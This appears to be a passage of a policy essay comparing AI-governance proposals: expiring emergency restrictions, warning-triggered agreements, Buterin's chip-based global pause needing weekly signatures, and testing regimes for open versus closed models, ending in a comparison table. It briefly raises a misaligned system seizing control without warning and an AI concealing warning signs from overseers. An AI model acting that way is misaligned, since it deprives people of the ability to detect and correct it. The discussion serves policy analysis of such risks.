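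People worried about AI risk would have to accept fewer restrictions now, and skeptics would have to commit themselves before seeing the evidence. The restrictions could also end on a fixed date unless a legislature renewed them, to keep emergency powers from becoming permanent.

How long restrictions last depends heavily on the rules for renewing them. If each yearly vote had a 30% chance of failing, restrictions would have about a 17% chance of surviving five votes. If legislators renewed them almost automatically, with a 2% chance of failure each time, they would have a 62% chance of surviving 24 votes. The emergency the United States declared after September 11 lasted at least 24 years. Requiring a larger majority each time, or fresh evidence of danger, would make automatic renewal less likely.

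Choosing the warning sign could revive the original disagreement, since worried people will want a low threshold and skeptics a high one. Measurements can also differ. IFP put the doubling time for the length of software tasks AI can do at about seven months, while METR's November estimate was 3.6 months. That pace would have nearly triggered an agreement set to take effect when progress became twice as fast as IFP's figure, though some of the difference between the estimates may come from their methods. Companies also hold much of the evidence, so outsiders would need access to it.

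Some disasters, such as a takeover by a misaligned system or a sudden coup, may give no usable warning. A law could also expire while the danger it addresses remains.

### Buterin's worldwide cut in computing power

Buterin's emergency proposal would cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99%, giving people a year or two to prepare for dangerous AI. In January 2025, he argued that a year of urgent preparation could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

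Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* describes a proposal to put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware. The chip would need weekly signatures from up to three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. Without them, the hardware would stop. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could practically exempt one data center. The scheme wouldn't cover people's own computers.

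That design deals with a common fear about emergency powers, because a government couldn't shut down its rivals' AI and spare its own. A company with ten times its competitor's chips would still have ten times as many when the chips came back on. Supporters of decentralization would have to accept a very powerful switch, and supporters of centralization would give up the option of letting a trusted project continue alone. Both could support the design without agreeing on which country or company is most dangerous.

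If the world's AI computing power doubles every nine months, about the rate Epoch AI estimated for new capacity, a 90% cut would return it to its level two and a half years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level five years earlier. By the same arithmetic, if every new chip carried the switch from now on, older chips would still make up a tenth of the total in two and a half years. The switch therefore has to be built into hardware well before an emergency, and every major chipmaker has to cooperate, including those in China.

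Coinlive reported that one critic called the idea naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. According to Coinlive, he had also proposed a more ordinary measure, making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for harm.

Even a perfect switch would have serious risks. If the hardware needed all three signatures, any one of the bodies could stop the world's data centers by refusing to sign, and might demand something in return for its signature. A pause would also interrupt defenders' work, including the design of vaccines. And armed forces would have a strong reason to build secret hardware without the chip, which would put them far ahead if everyone else stopped.

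### Would testing become a license to exclude rivals?

Supporters of open models have good reason to fear that an agency with the power to block dangerous models will use that power to protect established companies. Anthropic, which wrote the testing plan, earns its money from closed models. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* accuses a few frontier labs of portraying open models as dangerous and their own as the defense. A government could also block a company that had criticized it, as the Pentagon dispute suggests.

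Court review helps, but it may be too slow. If the developer of an open model had to wait as long for a judge as Anthropic did in the Pentagon dispute, the model might be obsolete by the time the developer won, even if the agency never had a good case. It would help more to set a short deadline after which the developer could publish unless a court had agreed with the agency. Anthropic also suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random, so that neither a company nor its rivals could choose the company's evaluator.

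### Is one dangerous open release too many?

People who worry most about misuse have the opposite complaint, because an open model that evaluators wrongly passed can't be withdrawn after release. If evaluators are right 99% of the time about open models above the threshold, then after 50 such models pass, there is about a 39% chance that at least one was dangerous. If a single mistake could lead to a pandemic, no realistic test would be good enough, and the only safe rule would be to publish no models above the threshold.

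Such a rule would work only if foreign developers followed it too. It would also block many models that are good at mathematics or programming but know little about viruses.

These two objections conflict, because a tester strict enough to satisfy the second would have almost exactly the power described in the first. The best compromise is probably to be strict only about biology, where a mistake could kill the most people, relatively few defenders need an unrestricted model, and filtering seems to work best. For other subjects, developers could publish after a short delay unless a court stopped them. People who think any authority over publication is illegitimate would still reject this compromise, as would people who expect a hacking model to cause a catastrophe.

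The table shows whether someone with each belief would still have reason to support each proposal. Many of the answers depend on how governments or developers carry out the proposal.

| Proposal | Access mainly helps attackers | Access mainly helps defenders | AI will advance very fast | Misalignment is likely | Governments can't be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tests for open and closed models | Yes | If most open models pass | If testers keep up | If tests can detect it | If courts must approve blocking |
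| Delayed release | For software, not biology | If the delay is short | No | No | Yes |
| Filtered open models | For biology, less for hacking | If useful skills survive | Untested on the largest models | No | Yes |
| Defensive acceleration | Yes | Yes | If people build the defenses in time | Against some attacks | If it adds no surveillance |
| Several developers, one safety floor | Yes | Yes | If rivals stay close | If the floor is high enough | If courts can restrain the enforcer |
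| Agreements that wait for a warning | If the warning comes before an attack | Yes | If someone notices the sign quickly | If the AI can't hide it | If renewal is difficult |
| Worldwide computing cut | As an emergency measure | If defenders can manage without data centers | If the chips are already in place | Yes | If no single body can misuse the switch |
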